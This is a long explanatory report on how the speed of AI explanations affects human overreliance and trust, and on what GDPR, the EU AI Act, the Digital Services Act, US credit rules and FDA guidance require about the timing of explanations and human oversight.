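In the main experiment, 316 people worked through as many puzzles as they could in 20 minutes. Some saw the AI's help at once, and others only after they had given their own answer. Half of the participants also saw timers, including a 60-second timer for each puzzle, but they could take longer. The accuracy score gives one point for the best medicine and half a point for an acceptable one. Overreliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when a better one existed.

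| When help appeared | Timers | Time per puzzle | Accuracy score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | No | 76 seconds | 0.77 | 41% |
| After own answer | No | 79 seconds | 0.79 | 36% |
| At once | Yes | 41 seconds | 0.74 | 59% |
| After own answer | Yes | 55 seconds | 0.76 | 44% |

Without timers, it made little difference when the help appeared. With timers, people who got it immediately overrelied much more, but they were 14 seconds faster per puzzle and about as accurate.

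At these average speeds, a person with timers would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with immediate help, and about 22 if they had to answer first. Multiplying by the accuracy scores gives about 22 points and 17 points. A hospital with a full waiting room might be better off with the design that has more overreliance, provided that the mistakes made with it are no more dangerous.

Swaroop and colleagues then examined whether the best kind of help depended on the person and the puzzle. They took a group that had received a random mixture of immediate help, later help and no help, and divided its members by how often they overrelied. On hard, timed puzzles, making the heavier overreliers answer before getting help raised their accuracy from 55 to 70 percent. The others were about as accurate either way, and usually faster with immediate help.

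This analysis was exploratory and needs a new test. But people's overreliance in the first ten minutes predicted their overreliance in the next ten, so a system might be able to learn fairly quickly which users to slow down. A bank using this approach would want a fast explainer for some loan officers and could use a slower one for others.

In a separate experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off between five-minute blocks. Once people had worked with timers, they kept up much the same pace without them. Loan officers who are used to rushing might likewise not use extra time if the bank gave it to them.

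### Why a drop in trust can be good or bad

Trust appears to influence what people do with advice. In another study by Srinivasan and Thomason, doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise. If a delay lowers trust, whether it improves decisions should therefore depend on how often the AI is right.

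The meal experiment gives a rough idea of where the balance lies. With the ordinary designs, people were correct 56 percent of the time overall but only 8 percent of the time when the AI was wrong. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, they must have been correct about 72 percent of the time when it was right:

(56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72

The same calculation for the forcing designs gives 67 percent. Forcing people to think therefore gained about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. If people behaved the same way with better and worse systems, these would be the results:

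| How often the AI is right | Correct, ordinary designs | Correct, forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | 51% |
| 75% | 56% | 57% |
| 79% | 59% | 59% |
| 92.5% | 67% | 64% |

Slowing people down improves their decisions when the AI's accuracy is below about 79 percent and worsens them when it is higher. The exact figure is uncertain, because the 5-point loss is inferred from rounded averages and people adjust their reliance to a system's accuracy. But the same reasoning applies to any delay that makes people more sceptical. With an AI as accurate as the one in the face-matching study, the larger danger is that people will ignore it.

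A faster explanation can also raise trust without improving decisions. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Eiband and colleagues that found little difference in trust between real and placebo explanations. If that holds more widely, a bank could replace its 40-second attribution with an instant, empty sentence without reducing trust. The loan officer would then have no way to find the debt that the model had counted twice.

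Srinivasan and Thomason's results suggest that a more useful way to save time is to show explanations only when they are needed. When they showed supporting explanations only to people whose trust was low, under-reliance among those people fell by 13 to 31 percent. Showing explanations to everybody all the time didn't bring similar gains. A system that showed explanations selectively could use a slower method for each one, but it would have to know when trust was low. The researchers could not predict this accurately from people's behaviour, so they had to keep asking people about their trust.

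### The missing experiment

None of these experiments showed people the prediction on time and varied only the delay before the explanation. Two surveys of user studies include no such experiment either.

Sperrle and colleagues reviewed 21 comparative studies published between 2016 and 2019 and listed what each one varied or measured. Their table has columns for whether an explanation was available, how much information it contained and how faithful it was to the model, but none for how long it took. They left out some rarely studied factors, so the lack of a column doesn't prove that nobody had studied delay.

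Fifteen of the 21 studies measured trust in the model, but only 3 of the 17 that used explanations measured trust in the explanation itself. Most of the 17 would therefore have missed a loss of trust in the explanation tool alone.

Rong and colleagues grouped the 97 papers they reviewed by whether they measured trust, understanding, usability or how well people and AI worked together, and listed 31 under trust. They draw three questions from these studies: what effects explanations have, how different explanations compare, and what other factors matter. Delay has no category of its own and would belong among the other factors.

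Both surveys are too old to cover the most recent work. The 2025 and 2026 experiments described here don't fill the gap, although an experiment that does may exist elsewhere. Spillner and colleagues showed the explanation together with the suggestion, Srinivasan and Thomason tested their pauses without explanations, and Kokje and colleagues let participants decide when to see the similarity score.

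A direct test could show everyone the same predictions immediately, some of them wrong, and the same explanations after a randomly assigned wait of, say, 1, 10 or 60 seconds. Half the participants could decide whenever they liked, and the other half would have to wait for the explanation. Comparing the two halves would separate the effect of missing an explanation from the effect of a forced pause. Each person should have only one waiting time, because habits formed at one speed can carry over to another, as they did in the alien experiment.

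If trust ratings vary by about one point on a seven-point scale, as they did in the driving simulator, the test would need about 175 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference between groups. With six groups, it would need more than 1,000 participants.

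## What data-protection law says about explanation speed

Lawmakers have limited how long organisations can keep some people waiting for an explanation, though nobody seems to have measured how the delay alone affects trust. In the EU, the main limits are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which governs how organisations use information about people. An organisation usually has up to a month, and sometimes three, to answer someone who asks about an automated decision. None of the relevant articles limits how long computing an explanation can take.

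### The GDPR's deadlines

The bank's duties to the loan applicant begin before its model makes a decision about her. If the bank makes important decisions by automated means alone, Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to tell her so when it collects her data, to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to tell her what the processing could mean for her. Article 14 sets similar duties for data the bank gets elsewhere, such as from a credit agency.

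After the refusal, Article 15 lets her ask for a copy of her data and, again, for information about the logic. Article 22 gives her a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or she has explicitly agreed to it. A bank that relies on a contract or on consent must let her give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

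Articles 15 and 22 contain no deadlines of their own. Article 12(3) supplies one for requests under both.

| Article | What the bank owes the applicant | When |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | General information, if the data come from her | When it obtains the data |
| 14 | General information, if the data come from elsewhere | Within a reasonable period and at most a month, or sooner if the bank first contacts her or passes the data on |
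| 15 | Her data and information about the logic, if she asks | Article 12(3) deadline |
| 22(3) | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Article 12(3) deadline for her requests |
| 12(3) | Information on what it has done about her request | Without undue delay and at most a month after receiving it, plus up to two months where necessary |

If she writes to the bank on 1 March, it has until 1 April to answer. It can extend the deadline to 1 June if the complexity and number of requests make that necessary, but it must tell her about the extension and the reasons for it by 1 April. If it decides to do nothing, it must tell her so by 1 April and inform her that she can complain to the data-protection authority or go to court.

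All of these deadlines limit how long the bank can take to answer a person. The letter reached the applicant after 69 hours, which was too late for the car purchase but well within the deadlines.

A rejected loan applicant may also have to ask both the bank and the credit agency for an explanation. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. If the bank takes a month to reply that her score was too low, she then has to ask the agency why, and the agency has another month to answer. She could wait two months, with computation taking up hardly any of that time.

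### Ninety seconds against a month

Generating a single explanation takes up almost none of the month the law allows. Wang and colleagues recorded an average of 90 seconds for SHAP on their slower group of models, which is about 1/29,000 of a 30-day month. The total time becomes noticeable only when many people request explanations.

| Requests | Computing time on one processor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90 seconds |
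| 10,000 | 250 hours, or 10.4 days |
| 28,800 | 30 days |
| 50,000 | 52 days |

If 10,000 requests arrive evenly over the month, the processor has about eight hours of work a day and no queue builds up. If they all arrive on the same day, perhaps after a newspaper story about the bank, the last explanation is ready on the eleventh day. That leaves the bank more than two and a half weeks to turn it into a letter.

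Preparing the letters takes longer than computing the explanations. If a clerk needs ten minutes to check and write each one, 10,000 letters take 1,667 hours, or about 11 full-time clerks for the month. Replacing the 90-second method with one that takes a tenth of a second would cut the computing from 250 hours to 17 minutes but would not reduce the clerks' work. A bank worried about its deadlines should probably look at its letter templates first.

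If 50,000 requests arrived on one day, a single processor would miss the one-month limit. Two processors would finish in 26 days, which leaves little time for anything else, and ten in just over five days.

The bank probably couldn't use the extension instead. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advises in its guidelines on access requests that a big company can't extend the deadline just because it receives a lot of requests. A sudden surge might justify an extension, but the Board expects companies that handle a lot of data to be ready for their normal volume of requests.

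The bank also doesn't have to compute an attribution for every applicant it refuses. Article 15 applies when somebody asks, so the bank can compute one after a request, as long as it has kept the inputs and the model version used for the decision. If the bank has since retrained the model, an attribution computed on the new version may not explain the original refusal.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

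Explanation run time matters under data-protection law only if the law entitles people to reasons for the specific decisions made about them. If a general description of the model is enough, a bank can write it once and send it to everyone. For several years it was unclear which of the two the GDPR required.

Before the GDPR took effect in 2018, researchers, journalists and government bodies widely reported that it would create a "right to explanation". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, argued that it would create only a more limited "right to be informed". They separated two things an explanation could cover:

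- **How the system works in general**, such as the types of data it considers and what a low score leads to.
- **Why it made a specific decision**, such as the weight it gave to one applicant's old debt.

Before a decision, an organisation can normally explain only how the system works. Wachter and colleagues allow an exception for models so simple that someone who knows the whole model could work out the result in advance. Articles 13 and 14 apply before a decision, so the information they require is normally general. Article 15 also applies after a decision, but it uses the same words about "the logic involved", and Wachter and colleagues read it as covering the same general information.

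The GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only in Recital 71. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but don't bind anyone by themselves. An earlier draft of the GDPR had included a right to explanation, and Wachter and colleagues inferred that lawmakers left it out of the binding text on purpose.

They also pointed out that even if the right existed, it would cover few decisions. Article 22 covers only decisions that are fully automated and have a legal or similarly significant effect. It does not apply if a loan officer really decides each case.

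Their reading was reasonable given the text, but the EU's highest court has since taken a different view of the central question.

### What the Court decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, identified in court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). The Austrian data-protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment to her, and D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from having to say more.

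In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled against D&B. The company had told CK little except that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Oddly, the information it had sent her suggested her credit was very good. D&B sent nothing further after the ruling, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

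In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The court used Recital 71 to interpret the binding article, so the recital's weak legal status mattered less than Wachter and colleagues had expected. The right is still narrow, as they argued, because it covers only decisions that meet the Article 22 definition.

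Most of the judgment is about what an explanation has to contain:

- The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can tell which of her data it used.
- The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A mathematical formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
- A complicated system doesn't excuse the organisation from explaining.
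- In a case like CK's, it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The CJEU left that to the Vienna court.

The judgment contains nothing on how fast an organisation must produce an explanation. It cites Article 12(1), which requires clear language, but not Article 12(3), which sets the deadline. The CJEU came closest to discussing timing when it reasoned that the right to contest a decision doesn't fully protect people who can't understand the reasons for it before contesting it.

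The words "actually applied" in the ruling favour faithful explanations, so a bank could take a legal risk by choosing an amortised explainer that is less accurate for unusual applicants. The CJEU also ruled that complexity is no excuse for failing to explain a decision. This probably means that a bank can't refuse to explain because its method is slow, although the court didn't discuss that situation.

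By contrast, the suggested explanation of how different data would have changed the decision can be quick to compute. The model in the section on run times has 20 features and, at the slower speed, does 1,000 runs a second. Trying ten other values for each feature, one feature at a time, takes 200 runs, or a fifth of a second. Trying every pair of features with the same ten values each takes another 19,000 runs, or 19 seconds. The sampled Shapley values for the same model took 3 minutes 20 seconds. The quicker explanation would also be easier to read, because "you would have got the loan without the old debt" needs no chart.

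CK's wait had little to do with computing time. Between the Austrian ruling of October 2019 and the CJEU's judgment of February 2025, 1,954 days passed, including 14 months in which the CJEU paused the case because of the SCHUFA proceedings. At 90 seconds per explanation, one processor could compute almost 1.9 million explanations in that time. The case then had to go back to Vienna because the CJEU only interprets EU law.

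### Does the GDPR imply a duty to compute quickly?

One could still argue that Article 12(3) of the GDPR indirectly requires faster explanations. The month is an outer limit, and the bank must answer "without undue delay" even within it. A bank that has the letter ready on the third day but sends it on the twenty-ninth has probably broken the rule despite meeting the deadline. By the same logic, a bank that needs four weeks of computing because it won't pay for a second processor might be causing undue delay.

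That seems right, but the duty would be to answer sooner, which the bank could do by adding a processor, switching to a faster method, starting earlier or sending a simpler explanation.

The right to contest a decision supports a better argument for requiring prompt explanations. The CJEU held that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they contest it, so an explanation that arrives after the deadline for contesting comes too late to help. If a bank allows 14 days for appeals and takes 28 to explain its refusals, applicants have to appeal before they know the reasons. But the GDPR sets no time limit for contesting a decision. The 14-day limit is the bank's own, so the bank can fix the problem without explaining any faster, by accepting appeals until 14 days after the explanation arrives.

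This argument is also weakest in the cases where speed matters most. The applicant can still contest her refusal a month later and may well get the loan, but too late to buy the car. A court would probably not interpret the right to contest as including a duty to meet a car dealer's deadline.

Data protection by design is the most technical of the possible grounds. Article 25 requires organisations to build data-protection principles into their systems from the start, with suitable technical and organisational measures. A bank arguably breaks this rule if it installs a model it knows it can't explain in time. Organisations must take account of the state of the art, which would support using a faster method once good ones are widely available, and of cost, which would support keeping the slow one if it is adequate.

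All three arguments support much the same conclusion. The GDPR governs how the organisation behaves, and a slow program becomes a legal problem when it makes the organisation answer late, badly or not at all. A court could one day find that a particular run time caused undue delay, but the ruling would depend on how many requests that organisation had and what it could have done about them. It would not give engineers a target in seconds.

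Run time could also matter when a person is supposed to check the model's decisions. If the explanation is slow, the loan officer may stop waiting for it and accept the model's recommendation. The human involvement could then be too limited to count, and the bank would unintentionally be making fully automated decisions under Article 22. A slow explanation wouldn't prove this, because the officer might be able to judge the application from the file alone. But a bank that relies on human review to stay outside Article 22 has good reason to check whether its reviewers get the explanation in time to use it.

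### How the procedure can cause delay

Letting organisations decide how quickly to provide explanations has a drawback, because some would prefer not to provide them. Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment gives these organisations a way to delay them.

The procedure for trade secrets can delay explanations. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Instead, an organisation that believes an explanation would reveal one must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case. This is fairer than a blanket exclusion, but the judgment sets no time limit for the weighing. According to Metikoš, the authorities are already overwhelmed, so organisations can easily use the procedure to stall.

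Metikoš is making a prediction about incentives and gives no figures on how often this happens. CK's case shows that a dispute over trade secrets can last for years, though hers began before the CJEU had set out any procedure. A faster explainer would not help, because the information the authority has to weigh already exists.

Metikoš also worries about explanations that arrive on time. Organisations choose and write the explanations themselves and have an interest in keeping people from objecting. Research on procedural justice has found that people can value being informed and heard even when it doesn't change the outcome. A prompt, friendly letter could therefore raise an applicant's trust in the bank and discourage her from contesting a wrong decision. The placebo explanations in the experiments pose the same danger, because people trusted them about as much as real ones.

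An explanation of the principles the bank "actually applied" has to be accurate, at least in its main points, so Metikoš goes a little too far in also complaining that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. However, the applicant has few ways to check whether the explanation is accurate. D&B's information conflicted so plainly with the decision that the court in CK's case noticed, but a letter that ranked a missed payment above an old debt when the model had done the reverse would look normal.

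### What the authorities have asked for and punished

In 2025 Hamburg's data-protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for breaching its duties to inform people and give them access (Clyde & Co, *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information*, 2025). The company used algorithms to decide on credit card applications without human involvement, and it turned down people with good credit. When they asked why, it didn't explain adequately. The authority lowered the fine because the company cooperated.

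The law firm Clyde & Co does not mention late answers or slow computing. The case shows that a poor explanation can be expensive, but it sets no precedent for fining a company because its explanation was slow. If anything, it should make a bank willing to spend longer on computing if that produces a better explanation.

In April 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority opened a consultation on a 31-page draft guide to explaining automated decisions, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The draft separates a general explanation, which an organisation should always have available, from a personal one that it gives on request. The personal explanation has to cover the data used, the weight of each factor and how they led to the result. The draft repeats the GDPR's deadline of one month to respond to a request, with two more months for complex cases.

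The Dutch draft names SHAP and LIME as tools for calculating the weights, although their run times differ greatly. It warns that either may be insufficient on its own, and cites a study that found no available technique yet explains a decision completely enough for the person affected. The organisation may have to add context by hand. The authority sees no adequate technique for some very complex models.

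An organisation could ask a large language model to explain its own decision and have a fluent answer within seconds. Under the authority's draft, this method fails the test because the model can't inspect its own parameters or training. For example, a model asked for the square root of 9 can answer "3" and add that 3 times 3 is 9, but this describes the answer, not how the model reached it.

The draft comes closest to a rule about run time in its advice on design. An organisation that wants to use an opaque model must work out beforehand whether it will be able to explain the decisions, and the authority links this to the duty of data protection by design. As PPC Land describes it, the draft does not require the organisation to work out how many seconds an explanation takes, but a sensible check would include multiplying the run time by the likely number of requests.

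The number of requests could grow if more people learn about their rights and use them. In a survey that the Dutch authority published the same month, nearly two in five of 1,480 residents didn't know that they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. With more requests, a method that easily handles today's number may need more processors.

The draft also addresses part of the problem Metikoš raises. An organisation with a real trade secret must still explain as much as it can, say that it has left something out and why, and tell the person how to complain. That person would at least get a partial answer while the authority considers the rest. The consultation closed in May 2026, and the authority planned to revise the draft before publishing a final version.

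On trust, the draft quotes a Leiden researcher who warns that people lose faith in automated processes, and eventually in official procedures generally, when they can't see that the processes are fair. The warning is about unexplained decisions, so it doesn't show whether a person who gets a good explanation on day 28 trusts the organisation less than one who gets it on day two.

### The United Kingdom, Brazil and Quebec

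The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with four new articles, which allow fully automated decisions more freely but set tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

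The new articles set no deadline for any of this. However, the articles let ministers make regulations about how and when organisations must provide the safeguards, so ministers could add a time limit later without another Act.

For access requests, the UK keeps the limit of one month, extendable by two more. But if an organisation reasonably needs to ask what information the person wants, the time limit is paused until they reply. If an applicant writes to a bank on 1 March, the bank asks her on 11 March to be more specific, and she answers on 21 March, the ten days spent waiting for her answer don't count, and the deadline moves from 1 April to about 11 April. The bank can't use this pause to cover the time its program needs to run, because the pause applies only while the bank is waiting for the applicant's answer.

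Brazil's data-protection law of 2018 has shorter deadlines. Under Article 19, an organisation must immediately confirm whether it holds someone's data or give access in a simplified form. It has 15 days to provide a full statement, including the criteria used. The immediate deadline is the closest thing to a speed requirement in any of these laws, but it applies to data that the organisation can look up without computing an attribution.

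Article 20 of the Brazilian law lets people request a review of an automated decision and clear information about the criteria and procedures behind it. The article sets no deadline of its own. A shorter response deadline can make run time matter even when the law doesn't mention run time. If the 15-day deadline also applied to these requests, the bank in the earlier example would have fewer than five days to write its letters instead of nearly 20, because its 10,000 explanations would still take 10.4 days on one processor.

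Quebec's privacy law for private companies requires a company to tell people that a decision was fully automated no later than when it tells them the outcome. If they ask, it must also give the reasons and the main factors behind the decision. The law doesn't require the reasons to come with the outcome, so a company using a slow explainer could still comply. Companies have 30 days to answer requests for access to personal data, but the section on automated decisions sets no separate deadline for giving reasons.

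None of these three laws limits how long an explanation may take to compute either, but three examples are too few to rule out such a limit in other countries' data-protection laws.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. National governments agreed their negotiating position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. Four days later, Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the European Parliament had not yet adopted a position. Negotiations on a final text couldn't start until it did, so the existing deadlines still applied at that point.

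In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital-rights group EDRi welcomed an early compromise in the talks because it seemed to have dropped the changes to Article 22. By June, a draft of the Council's position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again included a clarification about automated decisions. This would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

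The June draft would also make it easier to refuse abusive access requests, for instance from people who offer to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. Repeated requests wouldn't automatically count as abuse. Small businesses that have simple dealings with their customers, such as craftsmen, would have fewer duties to inform people when collecting data, though customers could still ask for access. A bank that scores loan applications is very unlikely to qualify for these reduced duties.

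Another change would extend data protection by design to companies that process data on another organisation's behalf, within the scope of their own obligations. That could include a firm that runs a bank's scoring or explanation software. The change might make suppliers consider earlier whether their customers can answer requests on time, but the draft's explanation of it doesn't mention speed.

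These proposals are more likely to change the number of explanations than the time allowed for each. Clearer permission for automated decisions could lead to more such decisions, and so to more requests for explanation. Wider grounds for refusing requests would reduce the number of explanations given. Governments revised the text again between June and October, and Parliament's members had put forward more than 1,000 amendments, so a bank could not yet reliably plan its computing capacity around the new rules.

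## Laws outside data protection that set time limits on reasons or human intervention

Some laws outside data protection allow organisations much less time than the GDPR's one month. For example, an online platform that removes somebody's post in the EU has to give its reasons by the date of the removal. None of the provisions described here limits how long a computer may take to produce an explanation, but a same-day deadline can rule out slow methods for a company that makes a million decisions a day.

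### The AI Act's right to reasons

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made using AI, but its full text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, sets no deadline. The right applies when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects someone and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include scoring loan applicants, selecting job candidates and assessing claims for public benefits. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

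Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right to an explanation. Shortly before the Act was adopted, an article from the research programme AlgoSoc questioned how much Article 86 would add if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but concluded that it could still be useful. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, find that the EU court's SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for Article 86. They still read it as somewhat wider than the GDPR because it covers any use of a system that could substantially influence a decision.

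A loan applicant could wait longer for reasons if a human is involved in the decision. If the model alone refuses her loan, the GDPR entitles her to an explanation, normally within a month. If a loan officer makes the decision but relies heavily on the model, the GDPR right may not apply, and she would need to use Article 86 of the AI Act, which sets no deadline.

A court might read a time limit into Article 86 of the AI Act. The Act's recitals state that an explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and an explanation that arrives after the deadline for a challenge would not do that. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should also guide the reading of Article 86. But that ruling set no deadline, and even if courts follow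 it, the GDPR's one-month limit would not automatically apply to Article 86.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, though it may have little practical effect before December 2027. The uncertainty comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026 and is separate from the proposed GDPR changes.

The amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendments did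 not postpone. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain that provisions the amendments did not change kept their original dates.

But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. Article 111 creates another obstacle. For a high-risk system already on the market when the postponed rules start, the Act will bind the organisations that supply or use it only if they later change its design significantly. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

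A private bank's existing credit model seems to fall within this exemption. An applicant refused credit in late 2026 could cite Article 86, but the bank would have a good argument that the article doesn't bind it yet. If the bank never redesigns the model, it might not be bound for years.

BEUC wants guidelines to strengthen the right. It asks organisations to explain significant automated decisions without waiting for a request. BEUC says an organisation that thinks it owes no explanation should give a reasoned refusal "within a short and clearly defined timeframe". It doesn't propose a number of days, and the limit would apply only to refusals.

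Explaining every decision would make run time matter more. Suppose a bank refuses 5,000 applicants a day and 50 of them ask why. At 90 seconds per explanation, those requests take 75 minutes of computing. Explaining all 5,000 refusals would take 125 hours, so the bank would need six processors to keep up.

### Reasons by the day a decision takes effect

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a hosting service to give a user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes the user's post, stops payments or closes an account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's rules. If the service has the user's electronic contact details, the statement is due no later than the date the restriction starts. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated tools and the ways to appeal.

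A platform that removes a million posts a day would need more than 1,000 processors to compute an explanation for each one if each took 90 seconds, but only two if each took a tenth of a second. The deadline includes no explicit limit on computing time, but only a fast method is practical at this volume.

The platform may not need to compute an explanation, because Article 17 doesn't require it to say which words or pixels triggered the software. It could fill in a template such as "We removed your post of 3 March because it breaks our rule against selling medicines. Our software detected it automatically." This takes almost no time, since the platform already knows the post, the rule and the tool. A bare "you broke our rules" would probably fall short, because the statement has to be as precise as reasonably possible and useful for an appeal.

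Whether a template works depends on what the software detects. If a classifier is trained to detect breaches of one rule, its output identifies the reason, but if the software gives only a general score for harmful content, a person or another system still has to work out which rule the post broke.

The platform could also meet the deadline by leaving the post up until the reasons are ready. The law would then delay the decision without speeding up the explanation, and a harmful post would stay online longer.

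People who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, have similar protection under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to turn into national law. Article 11 requires platforms to give written reasons when an automated system makes or supports certain decisions, such as suspending a worker's account or refusing payment for work. The platform must give these reasons without undue delay, and no later than the day the decision takes effect. Workers can also request a review, and the platform must then send a reasoned reply within two weeks. Of the time limits in these laws, this one is the closest to a deadline for human intervention.

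For a suspension, the platform has to fit several steps into the time available:

run time + human decision + writing and delivery ≤ time until the end of the day the suspension takes effect

If the system flags a courier for fraud at 10 p.m. and the platform suspends the account immediately, the reasons are due by midnight. An explanation that takes an hour to compute would be ready with about an hour to spare. If the system flags 30 couriers at once, one processor would need 30 hours to compute all the explanations. The platform could gain time by suspending the couriers the next day, but a real fraudster would have longer to steal.

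A template is less useful here because the directive requires a human to decide whether to suspend an account. "Suspected fraud" might be enough to open a letter to the courier, but the manager who decides needs to know what looked fraudulent. A list of the suspicious trips might be enough, which a database can produce without running an explanation method.

### Thirty days for refused borrowers in the United States

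Regulation B, the US rule on credit notices, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the outcome. If the lender refuses, it must either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. She then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer.

An applicant could therefore wait four months for the reasons. If she applies on 1 March, the refusal is due by 31 March. She can ask for the reasons until 30 May, and if she asks on the last day, the lender has until 29 June to give them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets regulators lengthen the first 30-day limit for particular types of credit but not shorten it.

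Regulation B includes a sample form on which the lender ticks reasons such as insufficient income. The form saves writing, but the lender still has to work out which boxes to tick. The reasons must be the main ones the lender actually used. Telling the applicant that her score was too low isn't enough.

The official commentary describes a quick way to choose reasons when the lender uses a scorecard that awards points for each factor. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and reports the largest shortfalls, which takes 20 subtractions for 20 factors. A neural network has no such points to compare, so the lender would probably need a feature attribution or something similar. Computing one would take very little of the 30 days, as with the GDPR's month.

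A lender covered by Regulation B might use a template to present the reasons it has computed for each applicant, or use the template instead of computing them. If the lender ticks the same boxes for everybody, the letters will go out on time but many of the reasons will be wrong.

### Understanding a system in time to stop it

Some rules assume that a person can understand a system before acting on its output. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the companies that develop high-risk systems, called providers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. These duties start in December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring.

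Interrupting a system can take much less time than interpreting its output. Suppose the 60-second alarm at the chemical plant protected a city's gas supply instead, a use on the Act's high-risk list. An operator could press the stop button within seconds, knowing only that something looked wrong. To judge whether the model was right, the operator would need an explanation within 25 seconds, which leaves time to read it and act. A provider whose explainer takes 90 seconds could supply the button but would struggle to show that operators can interpret an alarm in time.

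Article 14 refers only to the interpretation tools "available", which could excuse a slow explainer if no faster one exists for the provider's model. The system as a whole would still have to allow effective oversight. To achieve this, the provider could add a simpler display, give operators more time or limit what the model does without approval.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act bars the organisation from acting on a match until two competent people have verified it separately, with exceptions for police and border control. This delay may make a slow explanation tolerable.

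Article 13 contains the Act's closest reference to computing time. The instructions for a high-risk system must describe the computing resources it needs and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A provider could comply without stating how many seconds an explanation takes, but a buyer could ask for that figure, measured on the hardware described in the instructions.

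Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, which would help anyone who has to explain a decision later. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, sets no time limit for requesting or providing one, so a request could arrive after the provider has deleted the records needed to reconstruct the decision.

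### How the FDA treats urgent medical decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses lack of time more directly. Its final but non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out which software for health professionals the agency regulates as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes software that meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on those recommendations.

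In the FDA's view, software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have enough time for the review. The agency adds that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, increases when people must act urgently. This fits the alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, in which timers increased overreliance on immediate help.

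Failing the criterion doesn't ban the software. It means that the FDA continues to oversee it as a device. The guidance includes several pairs of similar programs, one of which the agency doesn't intend to hold to the device rules and one of which it does:

| Device rules not enforced | Remains under FDA oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
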